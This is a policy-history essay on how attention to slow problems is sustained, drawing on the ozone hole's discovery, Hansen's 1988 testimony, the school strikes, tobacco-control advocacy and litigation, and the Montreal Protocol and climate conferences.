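The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. The instrument used there measures how much ozone lies overhead by comparing ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with ones it absorbs weakly. Scientists express the result in Dobson units. One unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at normal surface pressure, so a typical reading of 300 units represents three millimetres.

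Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977 and wrote programs to process a backlog of handwritten readings. For an open day in 1983 he wanted to reassure visitors that spray cans and Concorde had not harmed the ozone layer, so he plotted that year's figures beside those from twenty years earlier. The annual figures had changed little, but the spring values looked lower. That October they fell below 200 units for the first time. The survey was short of money and had been considering ending the ozone measurements at Halley.

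Shanklin and his colleagues Joseph Farman and Brian Gardiner published the results in *Nature* in May 1985 as *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They noted that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so the cause might be chemical. They suggested that the extreme cold made the Antarctic air unusually sensitive to chlorine, which chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) release. They drew CFC concentrations upside down on the ozone chart, so that the two series appeared to fall together. Most scientists had not expected such large losses. The models of the time predicted an average loss of about 1% a decade, beginning high in the stratosphere.

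NASA satellites measured ozone over the whole planet, but according to a popular story, the agency's computers threw the low readings away. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, found that this was only partly true. The software flagged readings below 180 units as unreliable, but the team noticed the sudden increase in flagged data and investigated it. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain the delay from NASA's side. Processing was running about nine months late, so the team did not see the data for October 1983 until June 1984. They then compared the data with readings from the American station at the South Pole, which were about twice as high. The station's readings were wrong because its staff had read the wrong channels on the instrument. By December 1984 the team had better readings from the Pole, trusted its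 own data, and had submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, but the British paper came out first.

There were other missed chances. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values, but that centre worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no evidence that his letter reached the satellite team in Maryland. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, reported low ozone over another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed. Bhartia and McPeters were on the satellite team and have an interest in defending it. Farman was more critical in an oral history interview, recalling that NASA had been flagging something like 70% of the October data and that nobody had looked at it.

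### The map and the word

At first the *Nature* paper drew little response. At the Prague conference in August 1985, Pawan Bhartia showed a satellite map of Antarctic ozone for 1 October 1983, which made clear that the loss covered the whole continent. Later that month a colleague showed the map in Salzburg. Sherwood Rowland, who had helped work out the CFC theory in 1974, borrowed a copy and gave it to the *New York Times*. The newspaper printed the map on 7 November with an article by its science writer, *Low Ozone Level Found Above Antarctica* (Sullivan, 1985).

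Farman's team had not used the word "hole". According to *Joseph Farman 1930-2013* (2013), an obituary by a scholar who interviewed him, Rowland invented the metaphor. Gavin agrees that Rowland coined the word and identifies Sullivan's article as its first public use. Farman remembered it coming from a NASA press release and said no one quite owned up to it.

The image of an ozone "hole" came partly from how NASA's scientists drew their maps. They took about 140,000 readings a day, drew lines through places with equal values, and gave each band its own shade or colour. The vivid colours in some versions drew the eye to the region with the least ozone. A smoother range of colours would have shown a slope, and some ozone always remains inside the "hole". By the end of 1985 the team could also animate the maps, and television programmes in several countries showed the animation. The hole comes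 back every southern spring, so scientists have a new measurement to announce each year, while most disasters give reporters only anniversaries to cover.

### What the ozone hole changed

International efforts to limit CFCs began before the discovery was published, so the dates don't support the common belief that it produced the treaty. Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985, eight weeks before the *Nature* paper. The convention committed them to little more than cooperation on research, but they had also agreed to keep working towards limits on CFCs. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in the 1970s and was pressing for controls, along with Canada and the Nordic countries.

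Governments then signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. Some researchers thought that rising, ozone-poor air was diluting the layer, and others blamed the solar cycle. Susan Solomon and her colleagues had proposed in 1986 that reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds made chlorine destructive, but the aircraft expedition testing the idea was still flying when the delegates met, and its results came out two weeks after the signing. The central finding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antarctica's Ozone Shield Shrinks to Thinnest Ever*, was that chlorine rose over Antarctica as ozone fell. The scientists presented the details in Colorado in May 1988, and by then, according to *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* in *Physics Today*, the data left no doubt that CFCs were responsible.

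Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said the delegates deliberately left the ozone hole out of the talks because nobody could explain it. This was sensible, because if the hole had turned out to have a natural cause, opponents could have used that to reject the whole case against CFCs. But Bob Watson, the NASA scientist who led the international ozone assessment, showed delegates pictures of the hole anyway. One delegate compared the effect to a trial in which the judge tells the jurors to disregard something they have already heard.

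Bhartia and McPeters think the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing of the Montreal Protocol, but greatly helped the public and policymakers to accept the controls that followed. That seems about right. Before 1985 the case for action had been getting weaker, as the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. The hole showed that the models had missed something large, which made it harder to argue for delay. Still, ozone got much less news coverage in these years than the Chernobyl accident or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The effect is easier to see after 1988, when governments that knew the cause tightened the treaty in several steps.

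Gavin also points out that if Farman's team had not reported the ozone loss, NASA or the Japanese would soon have done so. The team's discovery therefore mattered less than the presence of several groups already measuring ozone over Antarctica.

### James Hansen in the heat

James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified to Congress about the greenhouse effect in 1986 and 1987, and few people noticed. On 23 June 1988 he testified again, to the Senate energy committee. Discover's *Endless Summer* reports that temperatures passed 100 °F (38 °C) in 45 American cities that day, and that a severe drought was ruining crops in the Midwest. Grist's *A climate hero* describes Hansen wiping sweat from his brow in front of fifteen television cameras.

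Hansen (1988) told the senators that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that scientists could now attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with high confidence, and that the effect was already large enough to affect the likelihood of extreme events such as summer heat waves. Reporters were most struck by his 99% confidence that the warming was not a chance variation, because most of his colleagues were still hedging.

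Senator Timothy Wirth, who arranged the hearing, told PBS in 2007 that his office had chosen the date because it was likely to be hot. He has since withdrawn another claim, that his staff left the windows open overnight so the air conditioning would fail. The day before the hearing, Hansen telephoned the lobbyist Rafe Pomerance to make sure journalists would come. But the Associated Press report from the day, republished in 2018, opens with Hansen's testimony that nobody could blame the current drought and heat wave on the greenhouse effect.

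Scholars disagree about why this testimony worked when the earlier ones had not. Besel (2013), in *Accommodating Climate Change Science*, credits Hansen's success in adapting his language to a lay audience. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, credits the drought. He argues that scientists' claims about warming got little public attention until the summer of 1988 frightened people, and that environmental claims do best when they can "piggyback" on a dramatic event. The wording and the weather changed together, so nobody can separate their effects with confidence. But Ungar's explanation also fits what happened next. If people listened because of the drought, they would stop listening as it receded, and American coverage did fall after 1990. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo then cooled the planet by about half a degree for a couple of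 years, which probably reduced attention further.

The summer had more lasting effects than the coverage suggests. The IPCC held its first meeting that November, though governments had begun planning the panel the year before. Environmental organisations also took up the subject. According to Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics, groups such as the Sierra Club had known about global warming since the early 1970s but had paid it little attention, because it did not seem like a "back yard" issue that would get people to act.

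### The school strikes

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a fifteen-year-old in Stockholm, stopped going to school and sat outside the Swedish parliament with a placard. Sweden had just had an exceptionally hot summer with large forest fires, and an election was three weeks away. Other pupils began striking too, usually on Fridays. The organisers counted more than a million strikers around the world on 15 March 2019 and at least six million people over a week of protests that September.

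The strikes were a form of testimony by people with no expertise but an obvious stake in the future. They probably account for part of the peak in climate coverage in 2019, along with the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C and two hot European summers. Green parties gained seats in the European Parliament in May 2019, and that December the European Commission announced its Green Deal, a programme to end the EU's net emissions by 2050. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court, ruling on complaints by young people including the strike organiser Luisa Neubauer, found that the country's climate law left too much of the burden until after 2030. The government then moved its net zero target from 2050 to 2045.

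Attention has not lasted as well as the laws. The pandemic ended mass gatherings in the spring of 2020, and climate coverage is far below its 2021 record. In Germany, where the movement was strongest, organisers counted about 1.4 million people on 20 September 2019 and about 75,000 on the same date five years later. The Greens lost many of their European seats in 2024, and Thunberg has shifted much of her campaigning to Gaza. A weekly strike has the advantage of recurring, but after a year or so it is no longer news, and unlike each spring's ozone measurement, it provides no new information.

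### Images people already had

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar later asked why the public took up the ozone hole so much more readily than climate change. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, he assumes that most people know little science and have no particular reason to learn more. He argues that they understood the ozone threat because it matched images they already had from popular culture, such as a protective shield that dangerous rays can break through. The threat was also concrete, because people could connect it with sunburn, skin cancer and the spray can in the bathroom, and could respond by buying a different deodorant or wearing a hat. Climate change felt remote and matched no familiar image, so scientists had to explain it from the beginning.

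This fits what people remember, since many have used the ozone hole to make sense of climate change. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* describes a popular belief that pollution has opened a hole in the ozone layer and that the extra sunshine coming through is heating the planet. People evidently remembered the image but learned the wrong cause from it, and somebody who believes it may think that giving up spray cans will cool the planet.

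Ungar's argument is less convincing as an explanation of policy. Americans had turned against spray cans in the mid-1970s, a decade before anyone saw a map of the hole. The greenhouse is a familiar image too, but it did not have the same effect. Giving up spray cans is also much easier than giving up oil and coal, so the ozone treaty might have been easier to reach even if the two problems had been equally easy to picture.

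### Whether an event needs something to point to

When the ozone hole became news, Halley had nearly thirty years of ozone records, satellites were in orbit and treaty talks were already under way. Some people conclude from this that an event has a lasting effect only if it draws attention to an indicator or organisation that already exists. Kingdon's view that symbols mostly reinforce existing concerns is consistent with this.

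Another event from the summer of 1988 had little behind it. Syringes and other medical waste washed up on beaches in New York and New Jersey, beaches closed, and that November Congress passed a law to track such waste. The tracking programme was a two-year trial in a handful of states. It expired in 1991, and Congress did not replace it.

But having evidence and institutions to cite does not keep the public interested. Hansen could cite a century of temperature records, and the school strikers could cite the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and the Keeling Curve. In both cases coverage fell within about three years of its peak, though the organisations and laws lasted.

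An event can also lead a government to create an indicator for a problem that had none. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the next summer a smaller leak at the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred to hospital. In 1986 Congress required American factories to report the toxic chemicals they release. The government has published the figures, the first national count of this kind, every year since the reports began. Congress was building on "right to know" laws that unions and local campaigners had already won in several states.

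## The view that standing advocacy organisations hold attention

The unions and campaigners behind those state right-to-know laws had been working on toxic chemicals for years before the Bhopal leak. Some political scientists think such steady work does more than any indicator or disaster to keep a slow problem on the agenda. An organisation with paid staff carries on after the public has lost interest, and if the national legislature won't act, it can turn to a city council or a court. Tobacco control is a good test of this view because campaigners have worked on it for more than fifty years against a rich, well-organised opponent, and governments have at various times funded the campaigning and stopped funding it.

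### The advocacy coalition framework

In the late 1980s the American political scientist Paul Sabatier proposed the advocacy coalition framework, which he later developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith. He thought researchers should follow a policy for at least a decade and look at everyone who regularly tries to influence it. In Cairney's summary, this group includes officials, legislators at several levels of government, applied researchers and perhaps a few journalists, as well as lobbyists. They form coalitions with others who share their beliefs.

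Core beliefs, such as whether freedom matters more than health, hardly ever change. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith compared changing one to a religious conversion. Beliefs about how far government should go on a particular subject may shift after an outside shock, such as a change of government. People give way most easily on methods, such as whether a tax works better than a ban. A defeat therefore tends to change a coalition's tactics but not its aims.

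Haas expected the members of an epistemic community to withdraw if the evidence turned against them, whereas Sabatier expected coalition members to interpret new evidence in light of what they already believed. A coalition is therefore a less reliable adviser than an epistemic community, but it is also less likely to give up.

An advocacy organisation needs money for salaries as well as shared beliefs, and Olson's argument implies that a large group of people with small stakes won't provide that money. In 1983 the political scientist Jack Walker published a survey of American interest groups, which suggested that many had solved this problem by finding patrons. Foundations, government agencies and wealthy individuals paid much of the cost of citizens' groups. This leaves the groups vulnerable, because a patron can stop paying.

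### Nonsmokers and health charities

The first American groups to campaign for nonsmokers were tiny. John Banzhaf, a young lawyer whose complaint had led to the 1967 ruling on cigarette commercials, founded Action on Smoking and Health to keep up the legal pressure. In 1971 Clara Gouin started the Group Against Smokers' Pollution, or GASP, from her home in Maryland, and people in other states soon set up their own branches. The groups objected to breathing other people's smoke, which gave nonsmokers a personal reason to join.

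Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and Minnesota passed a much broader law in 1975. In California, campaigners asked voters to approve statewide restrictions in 1978 and again in 1980, and lost both times after the cigarette companies outspent them heavily. They then turned to the cities, and San Francisco adopted rules on smoking at work in 1983. The companies forced a referendum on the rules and narrowly lost. The campaigners' group grew into a national organisation, Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, which advised campaigners elsewhere. Its sister foundation kept a database of local smoking laws.

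The big health charities had money, doctors and branches in every state, but for years they preferred research and education to lobbying. In 1982 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association set up a joint lobbying body in Washington. It pressed for the stronger packet warnings that Congress required in 1984 and for the smoking ban that covered nearly all domestic flights by 1990.

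By Marshall's count, the 1970s and 1980s were quiet decades for federal tobacco policy. Campaigners built most of these organisations and won hundreds of local laws in the same period. These gains are probably the best evidence for Sabatier's view, because nobody could have predicted them from the level of interest in Congress.

### From cities to states

A local law can help a campaign by giving state legislators a working example to copy, or end it by satisfying the people who cared most, so that legislators feel they can leave the subject alone. Shipan and Volden, in *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), call the first a snowball effect and the second a pressure valve effect, and they tested which was more common in American smoking policy between 1975 and 2000.

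Shipan and Volden studied state laws that restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted smoking in restaurants, or banned selling cigarettes singly or outside their original packets, a practice that makes it easier for children to buy them. For each type of law, they recorded whether each state passed its first such law in a given year, and dropped the state from the data once it had one. This left 2,256 observations. They then estimated how the odds of a state passing a law changed with the share of its population living in cities that already had a similar rule, using the nonsmokers' database for the local laws and counting only cities of 50,000 people or more. They also controlled for neighbouring states' laws, the strength of the health and tobacco lobbies, tobacco growing, the share of adults who smoked and the politics of the state government.

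On average, local laws had no detectable effect. The picture changed when Shipan and Volden let the effect depend on how professional the legislature was, using an index based on legislators' pay, their staff and the length of their sessions. If *P* is the index, local coverage changes the logarithm of the odds of a state law in proportion to

−4.54 + 14.03*P*.

This expression is negative for low values of *P* and reaches zero at about 0.32. The average *P* in the data was about 0.2, so the pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half the states. Where legislators drew no salary, the chance of a state restaurant law in any year was 4% if no city had one and close to zero once half the population lived under local rules. Where legislators were paid about $70,000, the same change in local coverage raised the chance from under 2% to more than 16%. At $35,000, the chance stayed near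 2.5% regardless of local coverage.

The effect of local rules on the odds of a state law also depended on the strength of the health lobby. Where health organisations were not among the state's twenty most influential groups, each additional 1% of the population under local rules cut the odds by more than 3%. Where they were in the top ten, each additional 1% raised the odds by just over 2%. Shipan and Volden suggest that without a strong group at the state capital, parents and campaigners stopped after winning locally. They advise campaigners in states with part-time legislatures against working only at the local level.

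This supports the case for standing organisations, though less firmly than the result on legislatures. When Shipan and Volden analysed the laws separately, the health lobby had a statistically significant effect only on those covering sales of loose cigarettes. Their measure of the lobby's influence came from a single survey in the mid-1990s and counted hospital associations and medical groups, so a state could score highly without a strong anti-smoking organisation. Neighbouring states had a more consistent effect. For a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with a law raised its odds of adopting one by 59%.

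### The industry's organisations

The cigarette companies had built standing organisations well before the nonsmokers did. In December 1953, as news spread that tobacco tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the largest American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, denying there was proof that smoking caused cancer and promising to pay for research. They set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to hand out the money. Much of it paid for research on other possible causes of cancer, such as heredity and viruses. In 1958 the companies opened a separate body, the Tobacco Institute, to lobby and talk to the press.

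The tobacco companies only needed the science to seem unresolved, so that legislators could wait for more research and smokers could put off quitting. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge found that the main companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

Sabatier's framework treats tobacco companies as part of a rival coalition with its own beliefs, but Cairney doubts that this describes them. Civil liberties groups may have opposed smoking laws out of principle, but nothing shows that tobacco companies did. British pubs fit the framework even less well. They opposed a smoking ban until 2005, when ministers put forward a plan that covered pubs and left out private clubs. The pubs' trade body, the British Beer and Pub Association, then came out for a complete ban because its members'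 interests had changed, though its beliefs could hardly have changed in a few months.

The tobacco industry was also good at choosing where to fight. It was weakest in city councils, where members knew the campaigners personally, and stronger in state legislatures, where it had lobbyists and gave money to candidates. So it asked states for pre-emption laws, which forbid cities to pass stricter rules than the state's. Tina Walls, a Philip Morris executive, explained in 1994 that these laws moved the contest from local communities back to the state capitals, where the company was in a better position. Many pre-emption laws were combined with weak statewide restrictions, so legislators could present them as health measures. Shipan and Volden could not find what led states to adopt pre-emption laws, because too few states in their data had done so.

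Tobacco-control campaigners in the states had full-time staff and, in some places, money from tobacco taxes. Yet Givel found mostly symbolic change, which suggests that the industry largely held its ground. An organisation that keeps attention on a problem may still face an opponent that is just as permanent and has more money.

### Lawsuits and the 1998 settlement

For forty years, hardly anyone who sued a cigarette company won, mainly because juries thought smokers had knowingly taken the risk. In 1994, someone sent about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor and campaigner at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, who worked for one of the company's law firms, had secretly copied them. In one paper from 1963, the company's chief lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling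 it. The university put the papers online in 1995.

State governments also began to sue. Derthick (2001), in *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco*, describes how Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating poor patients for smoking-related illness. The companies' usual defence, that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, was harder to use against a state. Moore and his partner, the private lawyer Richard Scruggs, commissioned a poll that suggested a jury would vote against them, so they filed in a court where a judge decides alone. In 1997 the judge ruled that the companies could not argue that they saved the state money through tobacco taxes and smokers' early deaths. The companies settled that July, shortly before the trial.

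Other states followed for reasons that had little to do with health. Once Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had settled, the tobacco companies raised cigarette prices across the country to pay them, so smokers everywhere were contributing to four states' budgets. Attorneys general in the other states could not easily explain to voters why their state was getting nothing. In November 1998 the remaining 46 states, including six that had never sued, signed a single agreement. The companies agreed to pay more than $240 billion over 25 years and to give up billboards and other kinds of advertising.

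Advocacy organisations did less than one might expect to bring about the 1998 tobacco settlement, which state attorneys general pursued with private lawyers. Voters elect the attorneys general in 43 states, and many hoped for higher office. The private lawyers, who had earned large fees from asbestos cases, paid the costs in return for a share of the winnings. When the states and the tobacco companies asked Congress to turn an earlier deal into law, the former Surgeon General Everett Koop and other health advocates wanted tougher terms. Senator John McCain rewrote the bill to suit them, the companies campaigned against it, and it failed in 1998. The final settlement was weaker than the deal the advocates had rejected.

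Derthick thinks the older arrangement, in which states and cities made their own rules, was more democratic and had not been ineffective. Smoking had already fallen a long way before 1994, which supports her. But the settlement raised the price of cigarettes sharply and changed which organisations survived. It closed the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, required the companies to put millions of internal documents online, and paid for a new foundation to discourage young people from smoking, now called the Truth Initiative. It did not require the states to spend their share on preventing smoking, and most spent little on it. New York takes in more than $1 billion a year from the settlement and tobacco taxes, but Colangelo (2026), in *Amid federal anti-tobacco cuts, NYS gets 'F' for prevention programs*, reports that the American Lung Association still gave the state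 the lowest grade for prevention.

### Campaigns in other countries

The international tobacco control movement began as a network of experts. According to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*, most of its members in the 1960s and 1970s were physicians and epidemiologists already campaigning at home in wealthy countries. Luther Terry, who had commissioned the 1964 report, told the first world conference on smoking in 1967 that the period of uncertainty was over.

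Tobacco companies that were losing customers in rich countries looked for new ones in Asia. *Success Counteracting Tobacco Company Interference in Thailand* describes a campaign group that started in 1986 and spent its early years on a trade dispute with the United States, which wanted Thailand to let in foreign cigarettes. An international trade panel sided with the United States in 1990. By then the group had staff and contacts in the health ministry, and it became a driving force behind two strict tobacco laws passed in 1992. Thailand lost the trade case but ended up with tighter controls, which would have been unlikely if nobody had been following the subject.

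Few poorer countries had a standing tobacco control group, or donors to pay for one, until the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg began funding such work abroad in the mid-2000s. His foundation has since committed more than $1 billion to lobbying, research, legal help and surveys, mostly in poorer countries, and the Gates Foundation joined him in 2008. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty gave these groups a common set of policies to ask for. But many of them rely on a couple of American donors, and the movement could lose much of its income if those donors withdrew.

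### A campaign that the government paid for

Britain's main anti-smoking group depended on the government it was trying to influence. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, published a report on smoking in 1962, and ministers largely ignored its recommendations. It published another in 1971 and founded Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), which shares only a name with Banzhaf's group, to support the new report. According to ASH's *Our history*, the health minister, Keith Joseph, gave it £125,000 to get started and said there would be no more. The department kept paying, however. Cairney cites an estimate that government money once made up 95% of ASH's income, and that the group therefore could not be too critical of ministers.

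Officials had their own reasons to fund a critic like ASH. By one account in Cairney's study, ministers used ASH's demands as leverage when they negotiated with the tobacco companies. ASH stayed out of the formal talks because it would not work with the industry. It became a full campaigning organisation under Mike Daube, its director from 1973. In 1976 it helped to set up a cross-party group of MPs on smoking, which gave it access to Parliament without going through the health department. The British Heart Foundation and Cancer Research UK later became its main supporters.

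Government funding for ASH was modest by the time the group had to oppose the government openly. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, lists health department grants to ASH of about £148,000 to £164,000 a year from 1999 to 2004. In those years the government preferred a voluntary code for pubs. A campaigner at ASH Scotland told Cairney that a landlord could satisfy the code with a window sticker saying that customers could smoke. ASH and the British Medical Association pointed to the laws in Ireland and Scotland and pressed for a complete ban, against the health secretary's wishes, and Parliament voted for one in 2006. Government funding may have made ASH more careful in the 1970s, but it did not keep the group quiet in 2005, when it also had the charities' support.

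In April 2026 the UK made it illegal ever to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, with the ban taking effect at the start of 2027 (*Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law*, 2026). The Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak proposed it in October 2023, and Labour carried it on after winning power in 2024 (Rigley, *Last generation of smokers*). Support from both main parties probably owes something to decades of work by Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) and its group of MPs. New Zealand also had established campaign groups when it passed a similar law in 2022, but a new coalition government repealed it in early 2024, before the sales ban had started.

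### The American cuts of 2025

The federal cuts of April 2025 were a test of what happens when a government abruptly withdraws from tobacco control. The Office on Smoking and Health, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had about 120 full-time employees, according to The Week's *The tobacco industry could be the beneficiary of health agency cuts*. It passed most of its $240 million budget to the states and ran a national advertising campaign, *Tips From Former Smokers*, in which people described what smoking had done to their bodies. After dismissing the staff, the CDC told the states it would not send their yearly payments.

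The private organisations reacted within weeks. ADA News' *Allocate $310 million toward tobacco control, coalition urges* reports that on 30 April the American Dental Association and 88 other groups, led by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, asked Congress to fund the office at $310 million. Five days later, twenty state attorneys general sued over the wider health cuts. In July a federal court temporarily blocked the layoffs, according to Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control*. In January 2026 Congress passed a budget with about $246 million for the CDC's tobacco work. The groups got less than they asked for, but they helped keep Congress funding a programme the administration wanted to close.

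Advocacy organisations could not get the CDC's tobacco programme working again. Its staff are on paid leave and barred from working while the lawsuit continues. On 15 April 2026, ACS CAN (2026), the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, and five other organisations wrote to the CDC asking it to bring them back. Late funding and the loss of expert advice have also hurt state programmes. Truth Initiative reports that Georgia's tobacco prevention programme shut down in May 2025 and that North Carolina's lost nine employees. Truth Initiative is a campaign body with a stake in the outcome, but news reports describe similar losses.

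The advertisements went off the air around September 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026), a *New York Times* report, describes a drop in calls to the telephone lines that help people stop smoking. At a company that runs them in 19 states, calls in the first half of 2026 were 25% lower than a year earlier. Officials reported a fall of about 45% in Texas. Nobody compiled national figures for the past year, because the federal employee in charge of them had lost their job. The effect on smoking may take years to appear, and it will be harder to see with fewer people collecting data. Surveys abroad were also at risk. The World Health Organization told The Examination that more than a dozen countries had sent their latest tobacco survey responses to the office for processing and kept no electronic copies.

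The tobacco industry's influence had grown in the meantime. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Reynolds American, which makes Camel cigarettes, gave $5 million to a political organisation linked to President Trump shortly before the government announced a policy that would allow more flavoured e-cigarettes. There is no definitive evidence that tobacco donations led to the end of the advertising campaign. In the summer of 2026 the CDC offered states $40 million to show old advertisements, compared with the usual $65 million, and it has no plans to make new ones.

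ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026) describes the situation that August. At the confirmation hearing of Erica Schwartz, the CDC's new director, Senator Tim Kaine asked whether she would follow the law if Congress funded the smoking office. She said she would always follow the law. The budget law requires the health department to keep enough staff for the work Congress has required, but it doesn't say how many.

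## The view that scheduled treaty meetings hold attention

The groups defending the CDC's smoking office knew when to press Congress, because it has to vote on a budget every year. Some treaties create similar fixed dates for slow problems by requiring members to meet regularly. Months before a conference, ministries agree on a national position and brief the minister who will defend it. Campaigners time their reports for the opening week, and editors decide whom to send. All of them have to prepare whether or not there has been a disaster or a new finding.

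The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made a related argument in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), that governments keep most of their treaty promises because they have to keep justifying their conduct to other governments, and that the threat of punishment matters much less. If so, a regular conference is useful even in a year when it decides nothing.

### How the ozone treaty tightens its own limits

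Most treaties change only by amendment, and an amendment binds a country only once that country has ratified it, often after a vote in parliament. The Montreal Protocol also has a faster procedure, called an adjustment. Under Article 2, members may use the expert panels' assessments to decide on deeper or earlier cuts to a chemical that the treaty already covers. The secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting. Members have always reached consensus so far, but if they cannot, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting.

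An adjustment takes effect for every member six months after the UN sends out formal notice of it, with no further ratification. The 1992 meeting in Copenhagen agreed both adjustments and an amendment. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments brought forward the end of CFCs and were binding on all members from the following September. The amendment added new chemicals to the treaty but applied only to countries that ratified it, which China did not do until 2003.

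The new chemicals included hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, which companies were using to replace CFCs. HCFCs also contain chlorine, but they mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. From 1996, the amendment limited each rich country's HCFC use to its 1989 level plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC use, with a phase-out by 2030. The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with the same amount of CFC-11.

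Members tightened this limit three years later. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lower the CFC percentage used to calculate it from 3.1 to 2.8. For a country that had used 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1989, this cut the allowance by 300 weighted tonnes. That equals about 5,500 actual tonnes of HCFC-22, a common air-conditioner refrigerant with a weight of 0.055. Members agreed on the change in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The Vienna meeting also gave developing countries their first deadline for HCFCs, a phase-out by 2040.

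In 2007 members brought that deadline forward to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment, and raised the cut required of rich countries by 2010 from 65% to 75%. Developing countries could accept this more easily because rich countries pay much of the cost for them through a treaty fund.

Companies then replaced many HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. These do not harm the ozone layer because they contain no chlorine, but many of them warm the planet more than a thousand times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Members could not limit HFCs by adjustment because the treaty did not cover them. Some countries proposed an amendment in 2009, and members took seven years of meetings to agree on one, in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Rich countries are to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. Now that the treaty covers HFCs,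 members can tighten these limits by adjustment too.

Ozone had left the front pages by the mid-1990s, so public concern can hardly explain the changes of 1995, 2007 and 2016. The yearly meetings kept a fairly small group of officials, engineers and companies working on the subject. Available substitutes also made agreement much easier each time, and nobody can say what the meetings would have achieved without them.

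### The climate conferences and their five-year review

Members of the 1992 climate convention have met every year since 1995, except in 2020, when the pandemic delayed the Glasgow conference. They have never agreed on voting rules, so a few countries can block a decision. They also have no equivalent of the ozone treaty's adjustments. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target for cutting emissions.

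The Paris Agreement tries to make up for this by requiring governments to submit a new, more ambitious pledge every five years. Each global stocktake takes place two years before the next pledges are due. The first, in Dubai in 2023, called on countries to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels, which no earlier conference had done.

The next pledges were due in February 2025, and only 13 of the agreement's 195 members met the deadline. About 120 had submitted one by the end of COP30, the conference held that November in Belém, Brazil. Missing the deadline evidently embarrassed governments less than arriving at the conference without a pledge. That supports the view that meetings hold attention, though the pledges added up to far smaller cuts than the Paris goals require.

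The COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, was due to end on 20 November 2026. *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that talks ran almost 50 hours over and produced no overall agreement. The main dispute was whether the text should repeat the Dubai commitment on fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected a draft without it.

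Accounts of the failure differ. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries. In Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the Turkish presidency say that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, but that the EU then raised objections over trade. The EU said it could not support a text that did not acknowledge the role of fossil fuels.

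Governments did agree on 36 agenda items, including new arrangements for a fund that helps poorer countries adapt. Scheduled meetings can evidently help governments settle routine business even when they make no progress on the central dispute.

### The tobacco treaty's conferences

Members of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, meet every two years and report on what they have done at home. They have spent much of their time at these conferences writing guidelines that explain in detail what the treaty's general promises mean. In 2008 members agreed on guidelines for keeping the tobacco industry out of health policy, and on others recommending that countries consider plain cigarette packets. Australia adopted plain packets in 2012. When several tobacco-producing countries challenged the law at the World Trade Organization, Australia could cite the guidelines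 in its defence, and it won.

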